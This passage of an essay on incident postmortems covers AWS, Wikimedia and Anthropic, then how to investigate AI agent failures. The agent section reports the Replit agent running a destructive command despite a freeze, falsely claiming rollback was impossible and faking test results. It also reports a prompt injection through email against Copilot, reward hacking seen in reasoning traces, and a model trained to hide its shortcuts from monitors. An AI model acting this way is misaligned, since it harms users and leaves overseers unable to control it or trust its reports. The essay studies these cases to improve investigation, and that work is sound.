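AWS calls the race condition "the root cause" of the DynamoDB failure, but the physician Richard Cook writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that "post-accident attribution to a 'root cause' is fundamentally wrong." Large systems have many layers of defence, he argues, so a disaster takes several small failures, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. Allspaw brought the argument to web engineers in a 2012 Kitchen Soap post, *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, and suggested that looking for the root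 cause of a failure is like looking for the root cause of a success.

The AWS case supports them. The race condition itself required a combination of the delay, the single age check, the newer plans and the clean-up. It explains why DynamoDB was unreachable for just under three hours, but not why the rest of the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. An investigator also needs the lease system, the backlog and the health checks to explain that. In *Post-Event Summaries*, AWS promises to publish the "factors that contributed to the issue", a phrase that describes its account of October 2025 better than "the root cause" does.

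Another objection is that investigators choose where to stop. In a passage that Allspaw quotes, Leveson gives several reasons for stopping. Investigators may have reached a familiar kind of event, or the first one they can do something about. The information may run out, particularly when the next step is to explain why a person did something. Or going further might embarrass the organisation. The five whys about AWS stopped because the information ran out. With access to the designers, the same questions could have continued into deadlines, staffing or the company's approach to testing, and any of those could have been named the root cause.

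The path to a failure also looks more obvious afterwards than it did at the time. Cook considers this hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents. Checking a plan's age only once looks careless to someone who knows about the blank DNS entry, but an engineer who had only ever seen updates finish quickly may have seen no point in a second check. Leveson treats "could have" and "should have" in a report as warning signs. She writes that an investigator can always find a better decision in retrospect, but that this doesn't explain why the actual decision made sense at the time.

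Bill Wilson, a professional root-cause investigator, replied to Allspaw in the comments on Kitchen Soap. He argued that complexity makes causes harder to trace but doesn't eliminate them, and that good investigators long ago abandoned single causes and "human error" as explanations. Allspaw answered that he was criticizing oversimplified causes, not causation, and that he had yet to see such careful root-cause analysis in his own industry. They disagree mainly about how most people use the term.

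In a comment on Allspaw's 2012 post, Wilson also gave an example of how useful a single cause can be. He had learned in the nuclear industry in about 1994 to expect two or three root causes, but his first big investigation found just one. A software supplier tested thoroughly for accidental changes but didn't test whether the intended changes worked. The same weakness had caused several other problems in the previous couple of years. Cook would presumably say, correctly, that each of those problems also required other conditions, but fixing the tests was still the obvious thing to do.

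Cook also doubts the value of fixes. He thinks an identical accident is already extremely unlikely because the mix of hidden faults keeps changing, and that most remedies only make the system more complicated. The first claim is too strong for software, where a bug stays in the code until someone removes it. For example, the Google Home bug of 2017 caused errors in May and a much larger failure in June. But AWS's experience fits the second claim. The company ran three independent Enactors to make the system more reliable, and the race condition arose between two of them. The safeguard for failed health checks removed working capacity. A new rule against deleting active plans would add another part that could fail.

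### Choosing where to act

A team can't fix everything, whatever it believes about root causes, so it has to choose what to fix. A commenter on Allspaw's *The Infinite Hows* made this point, adding that any choice will reflect the judgement of whoever makes it. Allspaw agreed and thought this was good, provided that the people closest to the work have a say.

The counterfactual test helps to narrow the list. For each factor, the investigator asks whether the incident would have happened without it. Without the delay, the slow Enactor would have finished before the newer plan arrived. With a second age check, it would have dropped its old plan. Without the clean-up, the DNS entry would have kept an outdated list of machines, many of which might still have worked. All three factors pass the test, so it can't identify one root cause. A reader of Allspaw's 2012 post described colleagues who overlook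 this, pointing to something that would have prevented the outage and concluding that it must be the root cause.

The test has other limits. If the shop's faulty release had also contained a bug that broke the checkout by itself, neither restoring the connection limit nor fixing the bug alone would have prevented the outage. Each factor would fail the test, so the team has to imagine removing both. Some facts that nobody would want to change also pass the test, such as the shop's decision to sell things online. The team must also specify whether it is asking what started an outage or what prolonged it. The lease collapse didn't cause the DynamoDB failure, but without it the disruption would probably have been much shorter.

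The answer is partly a guess, since it concerns something that never happened. Software teams can sometimes test it with an experiment. For example, AWS could delay an Enactor on purpose in a test system, with and without the second check, and engineers can replay an AI agent's run with one input changed.

Once several factors have passed, the team can compare what it would gain by changing each one. In the shop's fault tree, with independent events, stopping the script from copying bad limits would cut the monthly risk from 0.00494 to 0.002. Halving the chance that the check isn't working would cut it only to 0.00247, but would also protect against bad limits from a source that nobody has thought of. Five whys steers people towards the last answer in the chain, which isn't necessarily the best place to act. At AWS, a rule against deleting a plan in use would come very late in the sequence,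 but it would keep the clean-up from emptying the DNS entry however the old plan got there. The second age check would block only one way for the old plan to get there.

The best place to act also depends on who is acting. AWS's customers couldn't fix the race condition, but those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach the copies, although updates between regions were delayed. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage started discussions about redundancy, running services in several regions, and leaving the public cloud. A second region wouldn't have solved every problem, because for about an hour and a half some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region. Redshift was looking up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Still, for a shop that kept all its data in Northern Virginia, relying on one region passes the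 counterfactual test as clearly as the race condition does, and the shop can change it.

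## Do postmortems prevent repeat failures?

Teams make most of the corrective changes they track, though often slowly, and some of those changes have clearly limited later failures. It is much less certain that postmortems reduce the total number of outages. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of a space research centre, observes that well-known organisations publish their postmortem policies but rarely reveal whether the policies lead to lasting learning.

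One of the better examples comes from Google, where automation erased the disks of a whole class of machines. Three years later, a similar incident took a number of those machines out of service. The changes Google made after the first outage didn't prevent the second, but Google reports that they greatly reduced its reach and speed.

### From a finding to a finished change

Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, drew on thousands of Google postmortems and found that the most common failing was a lack of follow-up. They want each action item to begin with a verb, cover a narrow piece of work and make clear when it is finished. Each one also needs an owner, even if that person's main task is to find someone better suited. If the work falls to another team, that team should agree to it before the postmortem comes out. In the web shop, one finding might become a ticket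 like this:

| Part of the ticket | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | The release tool accepted a connection limit of 10 |
| Too vague | Improve the checks on settings |
| Better | Make the tool reject any limit below 50 unless a second engineer confirms it |
| Owner | The engineer who maintains the release tool |
| Priority | High, because the same mistake could happen tomorrow |
| Deadline | Two weeks |
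| Verification | Enter a limit of 10 in a rehearsal, and again whenever someone rewrites the tool |

Google ranks postmortem action items by the risk of leaving them undone, from P0 (a high risk of another incident) to P3 (a trivial risk). Any postmortem for a failure that users noticed must include at least one P0 or P1 item. On average, teams close high-priority items faster. But among the items still open, the P1s were almost as old as the P3s, so a high priority doesn't get an item finished once it has stalled.

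Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes its incident reports and engineering tasks, so outsiders can follow the work. Pope and Sillito (2026), in *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, collected 1,362 action items from 477 reports written between 2015 and 2024. About 30 per cent had no link to a task or a code change, so the records don't show whether anyone did them. Engineers had completed 72.6 per cent of the 810 linked tasks by spring 2025, compared with 61.6 per cent of a random sample of other tasks. Most of that difference arose because more of the other tasks were duplicates or invalid, so it probably doesn't mean that engineers were more diligent after incidents.

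Tasks from incidents were also slow to close. They took a median of 68 days, against 29 days for other tasks, and a quarter took more than 447 days. These figures leave out tasks that were still open, so the real delays are longer. Pope and Sillito read 33 tasks that had run late or changed priority in unusual ways. Some needed further investigation or scarce expertise, engineers put some off to do other work, and several had been forgotten because nobody clearly owned them. Engineers completed 88 per cent of the high-priority tasks and 43 per cent of the low-priority ones. But priority had no measurable link to how long a task stayed open, except for a small group marked "Unbreak Now!", which closed in a median of 12 hours.

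Pope and Sillito followed changes only until they entered Wikimedia's code, so they couldn't tell whether the changes reached the live system or prevented any failures.

### Strong and weak remedies

Safety engineers rank corrective changes by how little they depend on people remembering to be careful. The best option is to remove the hazard, followed by guarding against it and then warning people about it. Training and reminders are weaker than a redesign because people forget, and because even experts slip when they do something by habit. The shop could choose from any level:

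| Strength | Possible change in the web shop |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Let the software calculate the limit, so that nobody types or copies one |
| Add an automatic guard | Make the release tool refuse dangerous limits |
| Warn | Show a warning but let the engineer continue |
| Train or remind | Tell engineers not to copy settings from the test system |

Google takes the same view of software, and quotes the engineer Dan Milstein's advice to plan for a future in which "we're all as stupid as we are today". But this ranking covers only ways of preventing a failure. Lunney and colleagues warn against planning only to eliminate a failure when a faster alarm or a smaller first release could limit the damage sooner. They also warn against alarms that would catch only an exact repeat. The shop's alarm on successful checkouts avoids this problem because it would also detect failures unrelated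 to connection limits.

Hospitals often choose weak remedies. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) examined 302 root-cause analyses that one large American hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 proposed any remedies, for a total of 499 (the abstract gives 731, but the paper's percentages fit 499). Of these, 20 per cent were training, 19.6 per cent were changes to procedures, and 15.2 per cent were reinforcement of existing policy. Changes to the physical surroundings and computer systems together made up less than 10 per cent. In one case, after surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, the review team decided that the sponge-counting policy was effective as written, blamed human error and proposed going over the policy again at staff meetings.

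The hospital recorded 25 cases of objects left inside patients over the eight years. It analysed each one, but they kept happening. Kellogg and colleagues plausibly blame the weak remedies, but they had no comparison hospital and didn't check whether staff carried the remedies out. The ranking also rests more on engineering experience and expert judgement than on trials, which Kellogg and colleagues say nobody has done. Peerally and Dixon-Woods's later commentary, *Root cause analysis gone wrong*, concludes that it is still unclear whether root-cause analysis makes patients safer.

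Software teams have an advantage in preventing repeat failures because they can often build safeguards themselves. More than half of Wikimedia's code changes after incidents were to server configuration, with a median of six changed lines. Many adjusted monitoring and alarms, which detect a failure but don't remove its cause, though they don't depend on anyone remembering what was said in a staff meeting. This count excludes reminders and training, so Wikimedia may use them more than its code changes suggest.

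### How often do failures come back?

Whether postmortems prevent repeat failures depends on what counts as the same failure. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) compared cloud incidents with a database of earlier ones and scored each pair for relevance from 0 to 1. For 18.8 per cent of incidents, the closest match scored above 0.8, while 10.7 per cent had no match above 0.2 and were entirely new. Most incidents fell in between, resembling a past incident without closely matching it. Lunney et al. quote a colleague at Google who says that incidents rarely repeat but sometimes "rhyme". A high score doesn't prove a shared cause, because two timeouts can look alike even when one comes from a broken network and the other from a stalled program.

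Repeat failures tend to happen quickly. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) reports that 93.8 per cent of recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days, and that one type recurred 11 times in 15 days. A permanent repair that took 68 days, the median at Wikimedia, would be too late to prevent most such repeats. The two figures come from different organisations, but they suggest that teams should keep a mitigation in place until the repair is ready, as Google concluded after its speaker failed repeatedly in 2017.

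Repeated incidents also have a similar spread of severity to new ones, according to *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022), which covers more than 2,000 investigations of serious incidents. None of these studies compares teams that write postmortems with teams that don't. Some incidents recur because a team failed to act on what it knew, but others recur before anyone has had time to act.

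### What team debriefs can show

The best experimental evidence comes from studies of debriefs, in which people discuss how a task went and how to do it better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. Debriefs improved results by an average of 0.79 standard deviations across several kinds of training outcome. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical team that held a debrief would do better than nearly four in five teams that didn't. A 2013 meta-analysis found an improvement of 0.67 standard deviations in task performance alone.

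These effects are large, but they don't show that postmortems prevent outages. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for child-welfare agencies, points out that most of the rigorous studies took place in training. Typical participants were soldiers on navigation exercises or young doctors reviving a simulated newborn. They soon repeated much the same task, and researchers scored them on it. A software team may not see a similar outage for years, and discussion alone won't fix the faulty code.

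The evidence applies best to incident responders, because they do similar work each time and can practise. Google has new engineers act out an old outage, with the original incident commander present to make it realistic. This exercise is close to what the studies tested. Debriefs also work better with an objective record such as a video, and software teams usually have logs.

This kind of learning may never produce a ticket. John Allspaw told The Pragmatic Engineer that companies often confuse quick fixes with learning, and that they write most incident reports "to be filed, not to be read". At Honeycomb, a review might reveal that one engineer is needed every time a certain system fails. A colleague can then learn the system by working alongside that engineer, so that the engineer can take a holiday. This is a good reason not to judge a review by its ticket count, but a weaker reason to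 stop tracking tickets, particularly at a company larger than Honeycomb, which had only about 35 engineers at the time.

### Why one company can rarely prove the benefit

Suppose a company has four major outages a year on average, introduces better postmortems and has only two the next year. It would be natural to credit the postmortems. But if outages occur independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of exactly k in a year follows the Poisson distribution:

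P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 4, the chances of zero, one and two outages are 0.018, 0.073 and 0.147, which add up to about a 24 per cent chance of a year this good even if nothing had changed. Conversely, if the new reviews did halve the rate to two a year, there would still be a 14 per cent chance of four or more outages in the first year, and the company might abandon a practice that worked.

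More years of data would help. At the old rate, the company would expect 12 outages in three years, and the chance of six or fewer would be about 5 per cent. But in that time it would probably have replaced much of its software, hired engineers and gained customers, and any of these could change the outage rate. Companies also tend to reform their reviews after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. The count may also rise because people report more, as they did in Denmark.

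A large company could get better evidence by introducing the new reviews in some randomly chosen teams first and comparing those teams with the rest. A small company would do better to check each change directly, by testing whether the safeguard works and recording whether later incidents involve a fault the company had already promised to fix.

Many companies track mean time to repair instead, the average time it takes to end an outage. This average can rise even when the service improves. Suppose a service has nine outages of 20 minutes and one of 14.5 hours in a year, which gives a mean of 105 minutes. If the team then prevents five of the short ones, total downtime falls from 1,050 minutes to 950, but the mean rises to 190.

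The measure also depends on when timing starts. The shop's outage lasted 51 minutes from the faulty release, 47 from the first failed checkouts, and 24 from when the engineer declared an incident. An earlier alarm would have shortened the customers' wait, but the time measured from the declaration would still be 24 minutes. Total customer time lost is a better guide to harm, although one huge outage can dominate that too.

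### Anthropic's two postmortems

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of declining quality, about seven months apart. They offer a rare chance to see whether similar gaps returned after a company promised to close them.

In September 2025, after weeks of complaints about Claude's answers, Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. The first issue was a routing fault that sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model when it began on 5 August, and a routine change on 29 August raised the share to a peak of 16 per cent. The second was a wrong setting that made some models put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this bug in December 2024 with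 a workaround for a related problem. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed the deeper bug.

Anthropic's evaluations, the test tasks it uses to measure quality, had missed the decline. Such gaps are common in AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people rather than automatic monitors detected 38.3 per cent of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, against 13.7 per cent in its other services. A model that gives worse answers still responds normally, so an ordinary alarm for errors or delays may not go off.

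Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces new complaints to three changes in its coding agent, Claude Code. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its actions. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse. The company reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

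| Promise in September 2025 | What happened in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| More sensitive evaluations | Evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first; a broader set later found a 3 per cent drop from the instruction to be brief |
| Continuous quality evaluations on live systems | The faults were in Claude Code, and Anthropic doesn't say whether these evaluations covered it |
| Better tools for investigating users' complaints | Users' reports led Anthropic to the faults, but it struggled at first to tell them from normal complaints |

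By the time Anthropic published its September account, it had developed more sensitive evaluations and added a test for unexpected characters before each release. Anthropic doesn't mention the other promised changes in its April account, so outsiders can't tell whether it made them. The faults described in April were new, and evaluations of the model's servers could easily miss a bug that appeared only after a user had been away for an hour. Anthropic also chose the lower reasoning setting as a trade-off, knowing from its tests that it would slightly reduce quality. But the same broader weakness appeared in both cases. Several overlapping changes confused the investigators, internal tests missed the harm, and users noticed it first.

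After the first postmortem, InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and a plan that relied on more evaluations. More unit tests might have helped with the compiler bug, but they wouldn't necessarily have prevented the next incident, because the bug that erased Claude's reasoning got past unit tests, tests of the whole product, and code reviews by people and AI.

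Anthropic's promises of April 2026 are more specific. The company said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, gradually release changes that might reduce quality, and have more employees use the same version as customers. The first two are automatic guards if the release process enforces them. The company also added guidance to an instruction file for its own coding agent, but this is closer to a reminder.

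Anthropic tested one remedy against the original failure by asking its AI code reviewer to examine the changes that had introduced the forgetting bug, this time with access to all the relevant code. Opus 4.7, its latest model at the time, found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began giving its reviewer access to more code. The test is a better check than closing a ticket, but it covers a single known bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

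## What evidence does an AI agent leave, and can its own account be trusted?

If an AI agent, not an engineer, had copied the wrong connection limit in the web shop, the team could still ask why the value looked right. The agent would answer, often fluently, but its answer may have little to do with what caused the mistake. The team would therefore depend more on the records of the run. It could also put the agent back in the same situation and see what it does, which is impossible with a person.

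### What is different about an agent

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones, so an agent can take different actions when it gets the same input twice. One rerun without a failure therefore proves very little. If the agent takes a harmful action in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n reruns is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an action occurs in 2 per cent of runs, a team that reruns the agent 20 times has only a 33 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need 149 reruns for a 95 per cent chance. The same problem affects tests of a repair. An agent that still fails in nearly 6 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 50 runs without a failure.

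The cause may also lie in the model's training, which the team using the agent normally can't inspect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI update from April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even OpenAI was unsure why, but it suspected that several training changes that had each looked beneficial might have done harm in combination. A company whose customer-service agent ran on GPT-4o could have searched its own code without finding anything wrong.

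An ordinary postmortem can miss an agent's mistake. The blog post *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference* describes an agent handling a stuck queue. The agent read the correct instructions but mistook the problem for a different one and ran the wrong recovery script. In the box marked "Root Cause", the postmortem's author wrote that the instructions were incorrect, and proposed tightening their wording. The post recommends adding four boxes to the form: what the agent inferred, what it should have inferred, what information it missed, and what change to its information or tools would have led it to the right answer.

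Reruns have a clear advantage over interviews in the substitution test, which investigators use to judge whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing. They have to guess the answer for a person, but they can test an AI agent's mistake by giving another model the same task, tools and information. If most models make the same mistake, the situation probably needs more attention than the model does.

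### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt the methods that aviation investigators use to analyze human error. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are choices by the developer that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the scaffolding (the part of the harness code that connects the model to users and tools). In May 2025, for example, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

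Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent. The task may be vague, or the user's instructions may conflict with the developer's. A tool may be broken, unavailable, or more powerful than the task requires. The agent may lack information, receive false information, or read a web page in which an attacker has planted instructions.

Cognitive errors are the flaws in an agent's behaviour that lead most directly to the harm. They can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent adding payments to a website. It might overlook an existing page and plan a duplicate, or fail to understand that subscribers need regular billing. It might decide to build its own form for card numbers when the payment company offers a safer one. Or it might choose well but leave out the code that handles errors.

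"Cognitive" here refers to visible flaws in behaviour and doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person. System and contextual factors cause these errors, so an investigation that stops at "the agent misunderstood" is as incomplete as one that stops at "human error".

Each kind of cause requires different records:

| Kind of cause | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|
| System factors | System prompt, logs from the scaffolding, code, documentation, and a history of changes to the model and its training |
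| Contextual factors | The user's prompts, outside text that the agent read, and each tool's version, instructions, access requirements, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | The agent's written reasoning, responses and actions, with timestamps |

The records in the last row can also help test the other two kinds of cause. Rerunning the same version of the system with the same settings can help too.

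Without these records, investigators can't always tell why an agent failed. In 2025 researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues can't tell from the public information whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or recognised the instructions as malicious and followed them anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might solve the first problem but would do little about the second.

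Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the categories are loose. A badly chosen training goal, for example, could count as a system factor or as part of the task. A more serious gap is the lack of a separate category for managers. The aviation scheme that the paper cites includes unsafe supervision and organisational influences, and investigators using CAST would ask who gave the agent its access and what they believed about the risk. The framework is a good source of hypotheses about the agent, but investigators also need to ask about the people and organisation responsible for it.

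### The deleted database at Replit

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025, he was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without permission. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent ran a database command anyway and deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

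The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, so Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. This was false. Lemkin used the feature and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The day before, he had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with made-up data and false test results.

Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and the replies of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. It fits the three-part framework fairly well:

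| Kind of cause | What the public accounts suggest | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding | The freeze was only an instruction, and no software enforced it | The scaffolding's code and logs |
| System: training | Unknown | Reruns with other models |
| Contextual: tools | The agent could change live customer data | Its permissions at the time |
| Contextual: information | The agent lacked Replit's internal documentation | The full text it received |
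| Cognitive: understanding | It may have misread the empty results of a query | The query results and its reasoning before the command |
| Cognitive: decision-making | It acted despite the freeze | The whole conversation, in order |

SaaStr considers the agent's access to live data the biggest problem. Lemkin had not realised that the development and live versions of his application shared a database. The agent also had a clear instruction not to act, which SaaStr says Lemkin repeated eleven times in capital letters. A postmortem form that covers only the information the agent missed would have no good place to record that instruction.

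The command leaves the agent's intent unclear. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) gives it as "npm run db:push". In many projects, a command with that name updates a database's structure to match the code and can destroy data in the process. The agent may have been trying to repair a database it thought was empty. Its reasoning from just before the command might settle this, but the well-known screenshots show what it wrote after the deletion.

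Masad gave a more ordinary explanation for the false statement about rollback, saying that the agent didn't have access to the right internal documents. Replit's public guide did say that a rollback reverses database changes, as The Stack points out. But the same passage says that it affects "your entire development environment", which might leave a reader unsure whether it also restores live data.

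Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit (2025) announced on 1 August that the agent could consult the company's documentation. According to Replit's current guide, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while a published application uses a separate one. Separating the databases is the strongest change because it works regardless of why the agent ran the command. Access to documentation is weaker because the agent still has to consult it and read it correctly.

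Masad also promised a postmortem to find out exactly what had happened, according to NDTV. Replit could already see that a development agent should not be able to delete live data, but it would need the postmortem to learn why the agent ignored the freeze and whether it would ignore other instructions.

### What to keep, and for how long

A team that wants to investigate an agent needs four sets of records, and it has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong:

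- **The trace**, covering every model in the system, because one model often checks another's work.
- **The versions** of the model, the system prompt and the scaffolding, with the settings that control randomness.
- **The permissions**, meaning what each tool allowed the agent to do, and whose account or password it used.
- **The environment**, meaning the state of the data and tools before, during and after the run, including any errors.

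Teams are most likely to forget to record the state of the environment. The trace from Replit's agent might show that a query came back empty, but not whether the database was empty at that moment. To rerun the agent, the team would also need a copy of the database from before the deletion and an isolated environment where deleting it again would do no harm. Some evidence isn't in the agent's records. For example, when an agent uses someone's browser, only the user may know which permissions they granted in an earlier session.

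The same records can contain medical questions, passwords or a company's private code. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the full logs for investigators who ask. They suggest deleting the full logs after an initial period unless an incident requires more time, and keeping them longer when the stakes are higher, such as when an agent makes purchases or financial decisions. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely.

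Keeping records for thirty days is too short for some failures. If an agent set a low connection limit in the web shop in spring, staff might not notice until the Christmas rush. Most of the private material is in the prompts and the text the agent read, so a company could delete those after a month and keep version numbers, permissions and a list of actions for years. The remaining records would show that the agent had changed the limit and which model it was running on, though probably not why it did so.

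The law can require companies to keep and share such evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers of AI systems with systemic risk must report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events, a root-cause analysis, and a description of the outputs that led to the incident and of what contributed to them. Ezell and colleagues noted at the time that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information it should use. Without the trace, a company could describe the harm but would have to guess at much of the rest.

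Insurers may ask for the same records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. It also calls for compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents in the United States and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's reporting system for pilots. The voluntary part matters because companies unsure of their legal liability have a reason not to write things down.

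### Reasoning written during the run

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is the closest thing to a witness statement made at the time. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to read the reasoning of a stronger one while it worked on coding tasks. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the job properly. The monitor could detect this far better by reading the reasoning than by looking at actions and outputs alone. In one case, an agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code.

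However, the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces the answer. An investigator should therefore give more weight to a plan that appears in the text, particularly if the agent then carries it out, than to the absence of one. If the Replit agent had written that it would ignore the freeze, that would be good evidence of a decision-making error. If its reasoning didn't mention the freeze, the agent might have lost track of the instruction or considered it without mentioning it.

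This evidence will probably get weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text reason better without writing, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can increase a model's control over what it writes, as can training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

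Investigators may not know how much control a particular model has over its written reasoning. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures this control didn't exist yet.

### Explanations given afterwards

An explanation that the agent writes after the event is even weaker evidence. When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment", as Tom's Hardware reports. It also said it had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). These replies were new text that the model produced in response to an angry customer. Human feedback in training can reward agreeable answers over correct ones, so an accusing question may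 well produce a confession whatever the cause of the incident.

Parts of the confession are easy to check. The logs can show whether the agent ran the command, and the conversation contains the instructions it ignored. Its statement about rollback proved false as soon as Lemkin used the feature. But no log can confirm that the agent panicked. Lemkin also asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, but the number gave him no new information about the cause.

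Lemkin told Nolan that next time he would challenge the agent's account. A team can do this more systematically by giving 20 copies of the agent the same conversation and asking each a neutral question about what happened. If some write that they panicked and others that they misread a query, the team should not report any of these explanations as a finding in the postmortem. Agreement would make an explanation only slightly more reliable, because copies of one model can give the same plausible but wrong answer. It is better to treat the agent's explanation as a hypothesis and test it with a rerun. If the agent says it ran the command because the query results were empty, engineers can rerun it with the results restored and see whether it still runs the command.

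### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers can penalise a model in training when its reasoning reveals bad plans. Baker and colleagues found that mild pressure of this kind could produce more capable and better-behaved agents. But strong pressure can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour without giving it up, according to Ezell and colleagues' account of the study.

Google has since found a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes:

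| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61 per cent |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26 per cent |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the signs in its solutions are a good guide to how many it took. It would have mentioned 89 of them and left 11 unmentioned. By the end it would have taken 126, with 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. An investigator who counted only the mentions would have seen a modest improvement, and one who searched for suspicious words would have seen a dramatic one, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

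In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a finished model. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning had become less complete but not useless. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

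Such accidents have happened at Anthropic too. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that they can mislead investigators, who may conclude from innocent-looking reasoning that bad behaviour wasn't intentional. Later models could also inherit the problem if Anthropic trains them on reasoning from the affected ones. Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its own assessment of the risks. Where a company does rely on it, investigators should check the training history for any penalty that could have affected the reasoning before trusting it.

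### Is this the same as blame?

The argument for blameless review is that people who expect punishment withhold what they know. Danish aviation staff disclosed less once their reports were no longer confidential. Google's model similarly disclosed less under a penalty, while its behaviour got worse.

The Google case is clearer than Edmondson's hospital study because the researchers could check the solutions for shortcuts and compare them with what the model had written. A software team can likewise check an agent's account against its actions.

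A pilot who stays silent knows about the penalty and decides to avoid it, but training can teach an AI agent to leave things out of its reasoning without any such decision or fear. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so if a shortcut scores better when the reasoning doesn't mention it, training will favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A promise of immunity, which worked for Danish air traffic controllers, can't undo this. The training process has to prevent it by keeping the reasoning out of the score.

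Companies can still correct an agent's behaviour, because training, unlike a threat of punishment, can change it directly, whether or not the model could have recognised the mistake. After an incident like Replit's, a developer could reasonably train its agent not to run destructive commands during a code freeze. But if the developer also penalised the agent for writing that it planned to run one, the agent might delete another database and leave a trace that never mentioned the freeze.

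## How well can AI systems diagnose failures?

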